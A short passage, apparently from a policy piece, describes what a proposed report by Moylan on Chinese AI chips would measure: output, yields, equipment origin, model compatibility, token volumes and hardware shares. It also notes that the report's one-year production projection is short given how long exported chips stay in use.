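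Moylan's report would also cover chip output, factory yields and the origin of factory equipment, with at least five years of trends. It would measure how well Chinese chips run models trained on other companies' hardware, with and without translation software. It would also give the number of tokens Chinese models process worldwide and the share of the hardware that comes from each company. Those figures would help settle the dispute about substitution and fill much of the gap on adoption. But the report would project chip production only one year ahead, while chips exported today may still be in use in 2031.
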